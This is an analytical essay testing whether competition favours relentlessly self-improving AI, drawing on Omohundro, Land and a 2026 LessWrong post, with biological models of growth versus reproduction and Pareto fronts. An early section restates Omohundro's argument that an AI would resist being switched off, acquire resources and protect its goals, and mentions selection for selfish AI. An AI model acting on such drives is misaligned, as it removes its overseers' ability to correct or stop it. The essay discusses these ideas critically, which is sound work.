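# Fitness trade-offs and whether competition selects for relentless self-improvers

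## The claim that competition favours self-improvers

An AI system can use its computing time and money for the task in front of it or for becoming more capable. Some writers argue that systems devoted to raising their own intelligence will beat systems that serve any other purpose, so the systems that survive in the long run will have greater intelligence as their highest goal. The British philosopher Nick Land made this argument in blog posts during the 2010s. The pseudonymous writer lumpenspace (2026) restated it in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, written for the online forum LessWrong. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued something related, that natural selection among AI systems will favour selfish ones.

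The argument concerns evolution as much as AI, because it predicts which types will outlast their rivals. Evolutionary biologists have studied that kind of question for decades, looking at traits such as large brains, fast growth and the ability to learn, which help the animals that have them but also have drawbacks. Self-improvement involves a similar trade-off, because it means using resources now to raise one's own future capability, or that of one's descendants, when they could be used for something else.

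### Omohundro's basic drives

Land and lumpenspace both build on an older argument about goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps with other goals, as a chess player might want a faster computer to win more games. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that almost any final goal leads a capable AI system to the same short list of instrumental goals. He called these "drives" and defined them as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

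In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro considered a robot whose only goal is to play chess. More efficient algorithms or faster learning would help it play better in every later game, so it has a reason to improve itself. It can't play without power, so it has a reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off. Extra computers and energy would let it play more chess, so it has a reason to acquire them. If a change to its code made it care about something else, it would stop playing, so it also has a reason to protect its current goal. Very little of this depends on chess, and a system that sorted mail or proved theorems would have the same reasons.

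Omohundro also discussed competition, but gave it a smaller role than later writers did. His example was a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Such a person will keep travelling in a circle, wasting time and energy, and other people can make money from the inconsistency. Rivals in a market have an incentive to find such weaknesses, and so do competing species, so Omohundro thought that both economics and evolution push agents towards consistent behaviour. But this pressure acts only on weaknesses that a competitor is exploiting at the time. He expected a self-improving machine to also remove weaknesses that nobody had yet exploited, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

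Because of that proviso, Omohundro's argument gives an agent a reason to improve itself but does not establish how much improvement is worthwhile. It also concerns what a sensible agent would choose given its goal, and any kind of agent might win or lose in a population of sensible agents.

### Land's reversal

Land accepted Omohundro's drives but reversed the relation between means and ends. He argued against the orthogonality thesis, the view that an agent of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Land wrote that the drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes" in a post titled *Against Orthogonality*, quoted at length in Malcolm Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017). On this view there are no final goals beyond the drives.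 Every final goal in nature, he held, began as a means to something else and then outgrew its original function, a process he called "hypertrophy".

Land then argues that any competitive environment will favour intelligence that aims at more intelligence. An intelligence that works on itself gets better at doing so, and each gain leads to further gains. An intelligence tied to some outside goal has to divert effort to that goal, and falls behind. Land has readers well outside philosophy. Matthew d'Ancona, in *The New World*, places him at the centre of Silicon Valley's turn away from rationalism, and describes the 2011 collection *Fanged Noumena* as a book that everyone in those circles owns.

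Land's historical premise, that all natural values began as means, supports his conclusion less than he supposed. Pollack found the premise plausible, and it may well be true. But evolution has produced many final goals this way, including the taste for sugar, the love of children and the wish for status, and nothing in that history singles out intelligence as the one means that must become an end. Land's list of drives also covers self-preservation, efficiency, resource acquisition and creativity but omits the drive to protect one's existing goals, which Omohundro had included. An agent with that drive would try to prevent the change that Land predicts.

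### The restatement of April 2026

lumpenspace gives up a good deal of ground before defending the rest. Intelligence does not bring human morality with it, on this account, and a paperclip maximiser could exist somewhere in the space of possible minds. The essay separates "logical orthogonality", which is this claim about what could exist, from "empirical orthogonality", the claim that arbitrary and petty goals remain a plausible result once real training, self-modification and competition have done their work. lumpenspace accepts the logical claim and rejects the empirical one.

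The thesis concerns agents that arise, persist, improve themselves and compete in rich environments. Among these, lumpenspace writes, goals that naturally involve intelligence, keeping options open and learning more about the world have "a systematic Darwinian advantage" over goals that do not. Because the thesis covers only agents that already improve themselves, the losers are also self-improvers, but they improve themselves for the sake of something else.

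The central reason is that intelligence differs from other adaptations. A niche is the set of conditions and resources on which a type can maintain itself against rivals, and shells, claws and camouflage each help only in some niches. Intelligence, lumpenspace argues, is "fitness across niches", because it lets its owner work out a new solution wherever it is. Once intelligence exists, upgrading the machinery that makes expansion possible beats making more copies of the current design. lumpenspace adds that a narrow fixed goal continually handicaps the agent that holds it. Among the results that lumpenspace says would count against the whole position is agents optimising for intelligence routinely losing, in complex environments, to agents with rigid and narrow targets.

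A reader commenting on the essay pointed to ants, which are enormously successful because they fit their particular surroundings. The reader argued that software might favour this way of life even more strongly, since small programs could copy themselves using almost no resources and take useful mechanisms from one another. Vast numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might then beat a few very clever ones. lumpenspace answered that ants are not competing with people to rule the universe, and that if they were, people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt.

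The reader and lumpenspace both have a point, but the reader is counting ants, while lumpenspace is asking who could defeat whom. A claim about Darwinian advantage has to use the reader's measure, or something close to it.

### What selection requires

In biology, fitness is the rate at which a type leaves descendants or copies, relative to its rivals. A strong or clever animal that leaves no young has a fitness of zero. Selection is the change in a population that results when some heritable types leave more copies than others. Read literally, the phrase "intelligence is fitness across niches" confuses a trait, intelligence, with its effect. Intelligence may raise fitness in many niches, and by a lot, but how much it does so in any one of them, after accounting for its drawbacks, has to be determined case by case.

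In *The Units of Selection*, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions. The blog post *On Lewontin's principles* (2013) reproduces his wording. First, individuals in a population must differ in their form, physiology or behaviour. Second, different types must survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments. Third, fitness must be heritable, meaning that parents' and offspring's contributions to future generations must be correlated. While all three conditions hold, the population will evolve by natural selection. The conditions don't refer to genes or organisms, so people have applied them to cultures and could in principle apply them to programs.

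The natural candidate for the trait under selection is the improvement share, x, the fraction of its resources that an agent or lineage spends on self-improvement. (A lineage is an individual or program together with all its descendants.) Selection can favour a high improvement share only if AI systems differ in it, the difference affects how many copies they leave, and successors resemble their predecessors in it.

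Any of these conditions could fail. If a company gave all its systems the same fixed research budget, selection would have no variation to act on. A system that redesigned its successor from scratch might pass on none of its spending habits, in which case we could infer little about the next generation from its success.

A single permanent winner would also end the process, at least between rivals. lumpenspace calls this possibility the real crux. A system with a stupid goal might need to win only once, after which it could lock in its position and disable everyone else. lumpenspace replies that such a ruler must still repair itself, police its own descendants and prepare for threats it cannot fully foresee, all of which take intelligence. This shows only that the ruler would find intelligence useful, which is Omohundro's point again. Without competitors, or descendants that drift apart and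 compete, no selection would make the ruler value intelligence for its own sake.

### Three claims under one name

Biologists call a link between two traits a trade-off when gaining on one means losing on the other. Self-improvement competes with everything else an agent could do with the same resources, including making copies, defending itself and doing the work that supports it. Without that trade-off the question would be trivial, since every agent should improve as much as possible. The claim that competition favours self-improvers can mean at least three things. In what follows, W(x) denotes the fitness of a lineage that spends a share x of its resources on self-improvement.

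The weakest version of the claim is that some self-improvement is better than none. This means that W(x) is greater than W(0) for at least one share x above zero, so an agent that improves itself by the right amount will beat one that never does. This is very likely true in a changing environment with capable rivals, and few people would deny it.

A much stronger meaning is that more self-improvement is always an advantage. In that case, W(x) rises all the way from x = 0 to x = 1, and a higher share beats a lower one whenever the two compete. The winner might be called a relentless self-improver, an agent that keeps its share at or near 1 whatever the return.

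The remaining meaning is that one motive, valuing improvement for its own sake, gives an agent a competitive advantage. Suppose two agents both spend a third of their resources on getting smarter, one because it wants to be smarter and the other because it wants to win at chess. If this claim is true, the first agent will tend to leave more copies, at least over a long enough series of surprises.

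A toy calculation shows how far apart the first two are. Suppose a program divides each month between improving its code and earning money to run copies of itself, and suppose that a program which never improves can pay for one new copy a month. If it gives a share x to improvement, its earning power per hour rises to 1 + 3x times the old level, but only the remaining 1 − x of the month earns anything. The number of new copies is

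W(x) = (1 − x)(1 + 3x).

In this example, spending some time on improvement raises W, but spending more does not always raise it further. W is 1 with no improvement, peaks at about 1.33 when the program spends a third of its time on improvement, and falls to 1.25 at one half. At two-thirds, W is back to exactly 1. Beyond that, the program loses to a rival that never improves, and at x = 1 it makes no copies.

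The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out the accumulation of improvements, which Land would rightly insist on. If this month's gains carry over into every later month and make further gains easier, a lineage might do best to improve hard for a long time and copy itself afterwards. The best share of effort to devote to improvement could then be far above a third, and could change over time. But an agent that puts everything into improvement forever never uses what it has gained. Whether the best share comes close to one depends on how well the returns to improvement hold up, which the existence of feedback loops doesn't settle.

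The claim about motive is also separate. Even if W rose all the way to x = 1, a chess lover who understood this would also spend nearly everything on improvement, for the sake of chess later. And an agent could value improvement for its own sake in moderation, alongside other things.

Omohundro and Land need different versions of the claim. Omohundro does not strictly need even the modest one, since he argues from what an agent has reason to do, not from how many copies it leaves. Land needs the claim about motive. He has to show that competition works against even an agent that improves itself vigorously as a means to some outside goal, not just an agent that never improves. He relies on the claim that more self-improvement is always an advantage, because he holds that an outside goal handicaps an agent by taking effort away from improvement. If the best share of effort to spend on self-improvement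 is well below one, diverting some effort elsewhere may be no handicap.

lumpenspace sees part of this difficulty and says so. A paperclip maximiser can do science "for now" and hoard computing power "for now", the essay grants, without valuing either. The defence is that selection also tests whether a set of motives holds up under reflection, changes of worldview and unforeseen events, which is an argument about motive and has to stand on its own evidence. At the end, though, lumpenspace predicts that winners will route "more and more" of their behaviour through intelligence enhancement. That is a forecast about the improvement share, and it comes close to the claim that more always pays. The success of human beings, which is the evidence that comes most readily to mind, supports the modest claim well and the other two hardly at all.

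Critics on LessWrong questioned early on whether self-improvement is worth the resources it takes. In the discussion under *No Basic AI Drives*, one participant described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better successors that in turn design better ones, as "a resource that can be used, not a mandatory way of accomplishing goals". According to *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, an agent can instead apply its existing intelligence directly to its goals or acquire some other advantage, such as better sensors. Either may be the better choice if finding the next gain in intelligence takes too much computation and time.

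Put that way, the dispute is about what share of its resources a winning lineage devotes to improvement. Biologists know a good deal about quantities of this kind. Every organism divides limited resources between building itself up and everything else it has to do, and selection has been acting on that division for billions of years.

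## How selection divides resources between growth and reproduction

Growth is the closest thing most organisms have to self-improvement. A young plant can turn the sugar it makes into leaves, which will make more sugar later, or into seeds, but it can't use the same sugar for both. Large plants make more seeds than small ones, so some growth greatly increases the number of descendants a plant leaves, but an annual plant that only grew until the frost killed it would leave none.

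Selection acts on a trait through its whole effect on fitness, including the effect of whatever the organism gives up to have it, so it doesn't drive a useful trait to its maximum unless the trait takes nothing away from other uses. Strength, speed, size and intelligence all use food and time that could go elsewhere. Such a trait tends to increase only while a further increase adds more fitness than the organism loses by having less of something else. Once the gain and the loss are equal, increasing the trait further lowers fitness.

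The imaginary program described earlier, which divided its month between improving its code and earning money for copies, had a fitness of W(x) = (1 − x)(1 + 3x), where x is the share of the month spent on improvement. Raising x makes each remaining hour more productive, which adds fitness at a rate of 3(1 − x), but it also leaves fewer hours, which reduces fitness at a rate of 1 + 3x. At x = 0 the gain is 3 and the loss is 1, so the program should start improving. At x = 1/3 both are 2, and it should go no further. At x = 1/2 the gain is only 1.5 and the loss is 2.5.

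This marginal rule applies to the next unit of a trait, not to the whole trait. At one half, the program still beats one that never improves, even though it has passed the point where it should have stopped.

### Measuring selection on one trait

In real organisms many traits vary together, so it is hard to tell which of them selection favours. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, offered a statistical way to separate them. A biologist measures several traits in each individual, records how well that individual did, and divides the result by the population's average to get its relative fitness, w. A multiple regression then fits the equation

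w = a + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + error,

where each z is a trait and a is a constant. Each β is a selection gradient. It estimates how much relative fitness changes when that trait rises by one unit and all the other measured traits stay as they are.

The marginal rule follows once two traits depend on each other. If each extra unit of z₁ reduces z₂ by k units, the net effect of increasing z₁ is β₁ − kβ₂, and selection stops pushing z₁ upwards when β₁ = kβ₂. z₁ can therefore stay where it is despite a strongly positive gradient of its own, because the fitness lost through z₂ offsets the gain from increasing z₁.

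Lande and Arnold studied a very similar case. After a storm, Arnold collected 94 shield bugs from the shore of Lake Michigan, 39 alive and 55 dead. *Selection on multiple characters* (Holsinger, 2017) gives a selection gradient of +0.58 for thorax size, which means that a bug with a thorax one standard deviation above average, and otherwise average, had a relative fitness higher by 0.58. Yet the survivors' thoraxes were, if anything, slightly smaller than the average for the whole sample, by 0.06 of a standard deviation.

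Selection on wing size explains the discrepancy. Bugs with large thoraxes tended to have large wings (the correlation was 0.71), and the gradient for wing size was −0.74. The thorax therefore gained 0.58 from its own effect but lost about 0.53 through the wings and roughly another 0.12 through the head and the scutellum, a plate on the insect's back. The total is close to the small decline that Lande and Arnold observed. Thorax and wing size were correlated because of how the bugs' bodies develop, but the same arithmetic applies to traits that are correlated because they compete for food.

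Gradients as steep as these are unusual. Svensson (2023) reports in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* that the first large survey of published estimates found an average of 0.16, and that a later analysis suggested the true figure could be as low as 0.05 after allowing for sampling error. Even 0.05 is strong selection by the standards of population genetics. But a gradient describes the slope of fitness around the population's present average, and the slope can change farther from that average. Lande and Arnold's full method adds squared terms to the regression to detect such curvature. A positive gradient for intelligence today would show that slightly more of it increases fitness now, but not that more always will.

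### The Darwinian demon

If organisms could improve each trait without sacrificing another, selection would improve all of them at once. The ecologist Richard Law called the hypothetical result a "Darwinian demon". *The stagnation paradox* (Kokko 2021) describes the demon as a creature that matures at birth, lives forever and produces young at an infinite rate, so that its copies immediately fill the universe. No such creature has evolved, so something must prevent selection from producing one.

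Life-history theory is the branch of biology that studies how organisms schedule growth, reproduction and survival. Much of it concerns what they give up in one of these to gain in another. Parents with too many young, for example, have trouble surviving to breed again. *Detecting context dependence in the expression of life history trade‐offs* (Bliard, Martin and colleagues, 2024) traces such conflicts to the limited energy that any individual acquires and has to divide.

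The demon is useful for checking arguments about AI, because it is easy to imagine one by accident. A program that improves and copies itself faster than its rivals, and defends itself better, all with the same computers, is a demon. The absence of demons shows that limits exist, but not which traits limit each other or how severely. Biologists have had to work that out for each pair of traits, and they have given particular attention to growth and reproduction.

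### Growing first and reproducing later

The Israeli biologist Dan Cohen (1971), in *Maximizing final yield when growth is limited by time*, considered a plant with a growing season of fixed length. At every moment the plant divides what it produces between its vegetative parts (leaves, stems and roots) and its seeds. Let V be its vegetative mass, S the mass of its seeds, P(V) the amount that a plant of that size produces per day, and x the share that it puts into growth. Then

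dV/dt = x P(V) and dS/dt = (1 − x) P(V).

The problem is to choose x for each day of the season so that S is as large as possible at the end. Cohen found that the plant should only grow until a certain day, then switch entirely to making seed.

A gram of new leaf is worth as much seed as it can still help to produce before the season ends. Early on, this is far more than one gram, so a plant that made any seed would be wasting material. The leaf's value falls as the days run out, and when it drops below one gram of seed, the plant should move all its production from leaves to seed. Splitting production is never better than putting everything into the more valuable of the two, and their values cross only once, so there is a single switch, which mathematicians call a "bang-bang" solution.

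In a simplified version of Cohen's formula, a plant should switch from growing to making seed when the time left in the season equals one divided by its growth rate. This version leaves out the material that the plant can recover from its old leaves at the end. A plant that can grow by 5% a day should switch 20 days before the end. If the season were a month longer, it should still switch 20 days before the end and spend the whole extra month growing.

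Many organisms have no fixed season but may die at any time. For these, Jan Kozłowski and Richard Wiegert replace the days remaining with life expectancy in *Optimal allocation of energy to growth and reproduction* (1986). An animal should keep growing as long as the extra production from one more unit of body size, multiplied by its expected time as an adult, exceeds one. This is the same marginal rule, with an immediate loss weighed against gains spread over the future. High mortality or a short season therefore leads to early maturity and small adults.

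Many fish, reptiles and trees don't switch cleanly from growth to reproduction, but continue to grow for years after they start to breed. *Twelve fundamental life histories evolving through allocation‐dependent fecundity and survival* (Johansson, Brännström and colleagues, 2018) examines one of the main reasons: reproduction can bring diminishing returns. A water flea's brood chamber has limited space, and eggs from one mother may compete with one another for food. If all of a season's energy goes into eggs, the last part of it may produce few surviving young, in which case it is better used for growth. By varying how fast births and deaths rise with reproductive effort, Johansson and colleagues found twelve different shapes for the best schedule, from a single jump to a gradual increase that never takes up all the available energy. A clean switch is best in the simplest case, where each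 unit of reproductive effort yields as much as the one before.

### A ten-period example

The same reasoning works for a lineage of programs. Suppose it has ten periods, and in each one it either improves or reproduces. A period of improvement multiplies its capability, which starts at 1, by 1 + r. A period of reproduction yields a number of offspring equal to its capability. If the lineage improves for the first s periods and reproduces for the rest, its total is

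(1 + r)^s × (10 − s).

| Periods of improvement (s) | Offspring if r = 0.4 | Offspring if r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 19.2 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 26.9 | 8.1 |
| 6 | 30.1 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 31.6 | 5.8 |
| 8 | 29.5 | 4.3 |
| 9 | 20.7 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When each period of improvement adds 40%, a lineage leaves the most offspring by improving for seven periods and reproducing for three. It then leaves more than three times as many as a lineage that never improves. A lineage that improves for nine periods still leaves twice as many as one that never improves, but a lineage that never stops improving leaves none.

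When each period spent improving adds 10% to capability, the best choice is never to improve. Nine periods of compounding gains would more than double capability but leave the lineage only one period to use it. Compounding alone is therefore not enough to make improvement worthwhile.

A lineage that spends one more period improving gives up the offspring it could have had in that period, but raises the number it can have in every later period by a fraction r. This increases its total offspring if r multiplied by the number of periods left afterwards is greater than one, which is the plant's rule in another form. With r = 0.4, more than 2.5 periods must remain afterwards, so the lineage should stop improving when it has three left. With r = 0.1, more than ten must remain, so a lineage with ten periods in all can never meet the condition.

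### A longer or less certain future

The first lineage should spend seventeen periods improving if it has twenty, and ninety-seven if it has a hundred, so the best share of time to spend on improvement rises from 70% to 85% to 97% as the lineage's life gets longer. Even the lineage that gains only 10% a period should spend about half of a twenty-period life on improvement. If there is no last period, the problem has no solution, because the lineage would always do better to delay reproduction once more, but if it always delays, it has no offspring.

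These results are as favourable to Land's argument as biology is likely to provide. A lineage should spend nearly everything on improvement if it has a long, secure future and its returns never fall. Whether returns hold up is a large separate subject, but the requirement of a secure future is also very hard to meet.

Suppose that a lineage with r = 0.4 has a 20% chance of being wiped out at the start of each period, though any offspring it has already produced are safe. The best time to switch from improving to reproducing moves from the end of the seventh period to the end of the fifth. If the risk is 30%, the lineage should never improve. Improving is now worthwhile only if the lineage can expect to see at least 2.5 later periods, and at a 30% risk it can never expect more than about 2.3, however many periods remain. Rivals, accidents and people who can shut the lineage down can all contribute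 to such a risk, and a relentless self-improver is exposed to it for longer than any other lineage before it has a single copy.

The best strategy also depends on whether members of a lineage suffer the same misfortunes. In one example, a run lasts either six or ten periods, with equal chances, and nobody knows which in advance. A lineage that improves for seven periods gets 31.6 offspring in a long run and none in a short one, an average of 15.8. Improving for five periods gives an average of 16.1, and improving for four gives 15.4. If each member meets long and short runs independently, the average determines which lineage does best, so improving for five periods is best. But if all members meet the same runs at the same time, a lineage that improves for seven periods dies out in the first short run.

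When good and bad runs strike everyone together, the results multiply from one generation to the next, and the type that wins in the long run is the one with the highest geometric mean (here, the square root of the two outcomes multiplied together). That figure is about 12.0 for five periods of improvement and 13.3 for four, so the switch should come earlier. In Koshkin, Zalles and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal allocation in annual plants with density dependent fitness*, the same thing happens to plants: the more closely their lifetimes are correlated, the earlier they should mature. The type most likely to take over is roughly the one with the largest value of

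m − ρσ²/2m,

where m is the mean number of offspring, σ² is the variance and ρ is the correlation between the fates of individuals of that type. A variable yield does no harm when ρ is zero and a good deal when it is one. Identical copies of a program, which share every flaw and may run in the same data centre, could have a correlation close to one.

Uncertainty can also turn the single switch into a gradual change. Cohen found in 1971 that a plant facing seasons of random length should begin making seed while it is still growing, and that the period of overlap should be longer where seasons vary more. Amir and Cohen (1990), in *Optimal reproductive efforts and the timing of reproduction of annual plants*, showed that a sharp switch gives the most seed on average, even in a random environment. The gradual plan, a form of bet-hedging, gives less seed on average, but its yield varies less from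 year to year and it carries a lower risk of extinction, so it does better if selection favours long-run growth.

Another reason to reproduce early applies most strongly when the population is expanding. As Kokko explains, an offspring born while the population is small makes up a larger share of it than one born later, and can start having offspring of its own sooner. The ten-period example left this out because it counted only direct offspring. Suppose instead that every copy inherits its parent's capability and begins copying itself at once. At r = 0.4, a lineage that never improves has 1,024 members after ten periods, one that improves for the first seven periods has about 1,540, and one that improves for only the first four has nearly 12,900.

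lumpenspace argued that upgrading the machinery of expansion beats making more copies of the current design. In this example that is true for the first four periods and false for the remaining six. The advantage of being early disappears when the population has filled the space available and no longer grows. Under some kinds of crowding, selection then favours whichever type has the most offspring over a lifetime, however late they come. Kokko's conclusion is that nobody can choose the right measure of fitness without first specifying what limits the population, and the same holds for any forecast about programs that copy themselves.

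### Why the well supplied can be better at everything

If growth and reproduction compete for the same resources, the individuals that grow most should breed least, but biologists often fail to find this pattern in the wild. Large, fast-growing animals frequently have more young than small ones and also live longer, which looks like evidence that there is no trade-off.

Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong explained the puzzle in 1986 by separating acquisition, which is how much an individual obtains, from allocation, which is how it divides what it has. Suppose one animal obtains 100 units of food and puts 60 into growth and 40 into young, while another obtains 20 and puts 10 into each. The first animal puts more into both, yet either animal would have one unit less for its young if it put one more into growth.

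Which pattern an observer sees depends on what varies more. Let A be the amount that an individual acquires and x the share that it puts into growth, so that growth gets xA and reproduction gets (1 − x)A. If A and x vary independently, the covariance between the two traits is

x̄(1 − x̄) Var(A) − Var(x) E(A²),

where x̄ is the average share and E(A²) is the average of A squared. A positive result means that individuals with more of one trait tend to have more of the other. The left-hand term grows when individuals differ widely in how much they obtain, and the right-hand term when they differ widely in how they divide it. Where the rich are much richer than the poor and everyone has similar habits, the two traits rise together across the population, although each individual still faces the trade-off in full. Bliard and colleagues describe this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a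 relationship that holds within each case vanishes or reverses when one compares across cases.

Plentiful food can hide the conflict too. Studies of several species found no trade-offs among captive animals that could eat as much as they liked. Among the wild Soay sheep that Bliard and colleagues discuss, the harm breeding does to ewes is most visible when the population is crowded or the winter has been harsh. So a trade-off that can't be detected in good conditions may still affect which animals survive when conditions worsen.

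The same problem affects selection gradients. A male bird in good condition may grow a long tail and also attract many mates, even if females pay no attention to tails. Researchers using a regression would then wrongly conclude that the long tail helped him attract mates. Svensson recounts how Malte Andersson tested this in the long-tailed widowbird, in an experiment published in 1982. Andersson cut and glued males' tails to make them shorter or longer without changing the birds' condition. The males with longer tails attracted more mates, so the tail itself was an advantage in this species, which only an experiment could establish.

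The AI developers with the most money and computing power resemble the well-fed animals and tend to lead on many measures at once. Their models write better code and solve harder problems than those of poorer rivals, and they also serve more customers and do more research. Because developers differ enormously in what they can spend, van Noordwijk and de Jong's model predicts this pattern even if every hour of computing that goes into research is an hour lost to customers. Leading on many measures is therefore evidence of a large budget, but very weak evidence about how much service to customers a developer gives up when it does more research.

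A defender of Land could reply that the budget results from past improvement, since better models bring in revenue and investors, which pay for more computers, which produce better models. The point is fair, and Bliard and colleagues note that trade-offs become harder to interpret when acquisition and allocation depend on each other. But the growth models already include this feedback. A plant gets its income from the leaves it has grown, and the ten-period lineage owes all its later productivity to its earlier restraint. In both cases, a larger income still has to be divided between growth and reproduction, and more is at stake in each decision.

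A better test would hold resources constant. It could compare systems that different developers trained with equal amounts of computing, or observe what a single developer loses when it moves computers from serving customers to research. Equal budgets would also make it easier to see whether a system that is better at one task must be worse at another, because large differences in spending can hide that trade-off.

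## Pareto fronts and what they predict

Suppose three programs had the same training budget. A scores 9 for writing code and 3 for translation, B scores 5 and 8, and C scores 4 and 6. A user might want A or B, depending on the work, but has no reason to choose C, because B is better at both tasks. The Pareto front, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, is the set of designs left after removing every one like C. Those designs can't get better at one task without getting worse at another.

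Natural selection does the same crossing out whenever B and C compete, so living things should lie on or near such fronts. In 2012, Oren Shoval and colleagues in Uri Alon's laboratory at the Weizmann Institute in Israel published a theory in *Science* of what these fronts should look like. The theory predicts where specialists should win and where compromises should, which we need to know about an agent that specialises in improving itself.

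### From tasks to triangles

Sheftel, Shoval and colleagues (2013), in *The geometry of the Pareto front in biological phenotype space*, set out the theory in steps. Take the beak of a bird. Its length, depth and other measurements make it a point, v, in a space with one axis for each trait. The bird uses its beak for several tasks, such as cracking seeds and picking up insects, and for each task i a performance function pᵢ(v) gives how well a beak of that shape does the job. These functions are the same everywhere. What varies from niche to niche is how much each task matters, so fitness in niche h is

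F(v) = f_h(p₁(v), p₂(v), …, p_k(v)).

The theory doesn't require the exact form of f_h, only that it increases whenever performance at any task increases. Hard seeds may matter most on one island and insects on another, but being worse at eating both isn't an advantage on either island.

Three further assumptions determine the front's shape: each task has a single best design, called its archetype; performance at the task falls as a design gets farther from that archetype; and distance is measured the same way for every task. With two tasks, the front is then the straight line between the two archetypes. Sun and Zhang's *Rampant False Detection of Adaptive Phenotypic Optimization by ParTI-Based Pareto Front Inference* gives the short proof before criticising how biologists have applied the theory.

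If the best beak for seeds is at the point (0, 0) and the best beak for insects is at (10, 0), a beak at (4, 3) is 5 units from the seed archetype and about 6.7 from the insect archetype. A beak at (4, 0) is only 4 and 6 units away, so it is better at both tasks. Any beak off the line between the two archetypes is likewise worse at both tasks than the nearest point on the line. A beak on the line can only move closer to one archetype by moving away from the other.

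Three tasks give a filled triangle, four give a tetrahedron, and in general every design on the front is a mixture of the archetypes,

v = θ₁A₁ + θ₂A₂ + … + θ_kA_k,

where the θs are shares that add up to one and none is negative. The beak at (4, 0) is 60% seed-cracker and 40% insect-picker. Species near a corner are specialists and those in the middle are generalists.

This prediction is bold because it doesn't depend on how many traits researchers measure. Even if they measure fifty, the species should lie on a flat triangle if those traits serve three tasks. A cloud of points without corners would count against the theory. Researchers also don't have to know the tasks beforehand, since they can find the corners first and then look at what the species nearest each corner have in common.

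The assumption about distance is the least realistic, since cracking seeds may depend mainly on a beak's depth and catching insects mainly on its length. Sheftel and colleagues therefore gave each task its own measure of distance. Lines of equal performance around an archetype are circles if the two traits matter equally to the task and ellipses if one matters more. The front consists of the points where a line for one task just touches a line for the other. When the ellipses differ between tasks, the front is usually part of a hyperbola, but the bend tends to be slight. If one task has circles and the other has ellipses twice as long as they are wide, the front deviates from the straight line between its ends by at most a sixth of that line's length.

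Very long, thin ellipses can bend the front much further, and a front for three tasks may break into separate pieces. Sheftel and colleagues fitted a curved triangle by hand to the wings and body masses of 108 bat species. It fits quite well, but fitting a curved triangle is a weaker test than fitting a straight one, because the curves can be adjusted to suit the data.

### Mammals, birds and ammonites

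Large animals tend to live longer than small ones, and biologists have often described lifespan as rising with the fourth root of body mass. That rule explains only about 35% of the variation. In *The Mass-Longevity Triangle* (2015), Szekely, Korem and colleagues plotted the longest recorded lifespan against body mass on logarithmic scales for 1,086 species of birds and 1,019 of mammals, and found that the points filled a triangle.

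Whales are near one corner of the triangle, at about 30 tonnes and 80 years. Shrews are near another, at 4.5 grams and about 3 years. Bats are near the third. A typical bat weighs only 7.7 grams, but its recorded lifespan is 29 years, nine times a shrew's. Szekely and colleagues tested the fit by shuffling the masses and lifespans among species many times. Only 0.5% of the shuffled sets filled a triangle as well as the real data did.

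They then looked for the task each corner corresponds to. Litters are largest and most frequent near the shrew corner, which suggests that its task is fast reproduction under heavy predation, much as the growth models would predict. Animals near the whale corner have few young and are too big for most predators. Near the bat corner, bats escape predators by flying and naked mole rats by living underground. Among birds, flightless ones such as ostriches and penguins are the farthest from this corner. Primates are fairly close to it, but so are tree squirrels, so living in trees is a likelier explanation than intelligence. When Szekely and colleagues added age at maturity and birth weight, they found signs of a fourth corner near bears and other large carnivores, though the data for it are thin.

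All of these species are alive now or were recently, so they offer only one run of evolution. Ammonites, relatives of squid that lived in coiled shells in the sea from about 400 to 65 million years ago, offer several because mass extinctions nearly wiped them out more than once. Tendler, Mayo and Alon (2015) analysed 990 genera in *Evolutionary tradeoffs, Pareto optimality and the morphology of ammonite shells*. They used measurements introduced by the palaeontologist David Raup, including how fast the spiral widens with each turn (W) and how large its open centre is relative to the whole shell (D).

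The shells fill a triangle in a plot of W against D, and they filled nearly the same triangle again after each extinction. The overlap between triangles from different periods was 71% to 84% of the total area the two covered. Each new radiation began with very few survivors. Five genera survived the extinction 359 million years ago, and two survived the one 252 million years ago.

Tendler and colleagues could also calculate or look up how well different shells would have worked. The shell that encloses the most space for its material has D = 0.67 and W = 1, fairly close to a corner at 0.7 and 1.35. In water tests of plexiglass models, the shell with the least drag was almost exactly at another corner. They proposed that the remaining corner is best for rapid growth. Their growth function peaks nearby, but they chose it from several candidates after seeing where the corner was, so that match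 is weaker evidence. Adding a third measurement, the shape of the shell's opening, turns the triangle into a pyramid with five corners.

### Triangles without trade-offs

The biologist Pim Edelaar objected in 2013 that such shapes can have other causes. Suppose that three ancestral species differ by chance, and that each gives rise to dozens of species that resemble it. A plot of the descendants will show three clusters, which together form a triangle. One of Shoval's original examples used the beaks of many individual finches from only six species, so Edelaar counted at most six independent data points.

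Sun and Zhang measured how often this happens. They simulated 100 traits drifting at random, without selection, through a family tree of 100 species. They then ran the results through ParTI, the program Alon's group wrote to detect fronts. It reported a statistically significant front in 75 of 100 runs. In 72 of those 75, every corner also had distinctive features, the kind biologists use to infer tasks. When the simulated species were all equally related, the program found no fronts.

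The analysis can also create triangles. Researchers have to decide which measurements to leave out and how many corners to look for, and each option they try is another chance to find a front by luck. Using random traits from unrelated individuals and one fixed procedure, Sun and Zhang found false fronts 4% of the time, about what a sound test should give. When they tried ten cut-offs for discarding traits and counted a front if any cut-off produced one, the rate was 81%. They concluded that almost all the fronts found with ParTI should be considered false until better methods confirm them.

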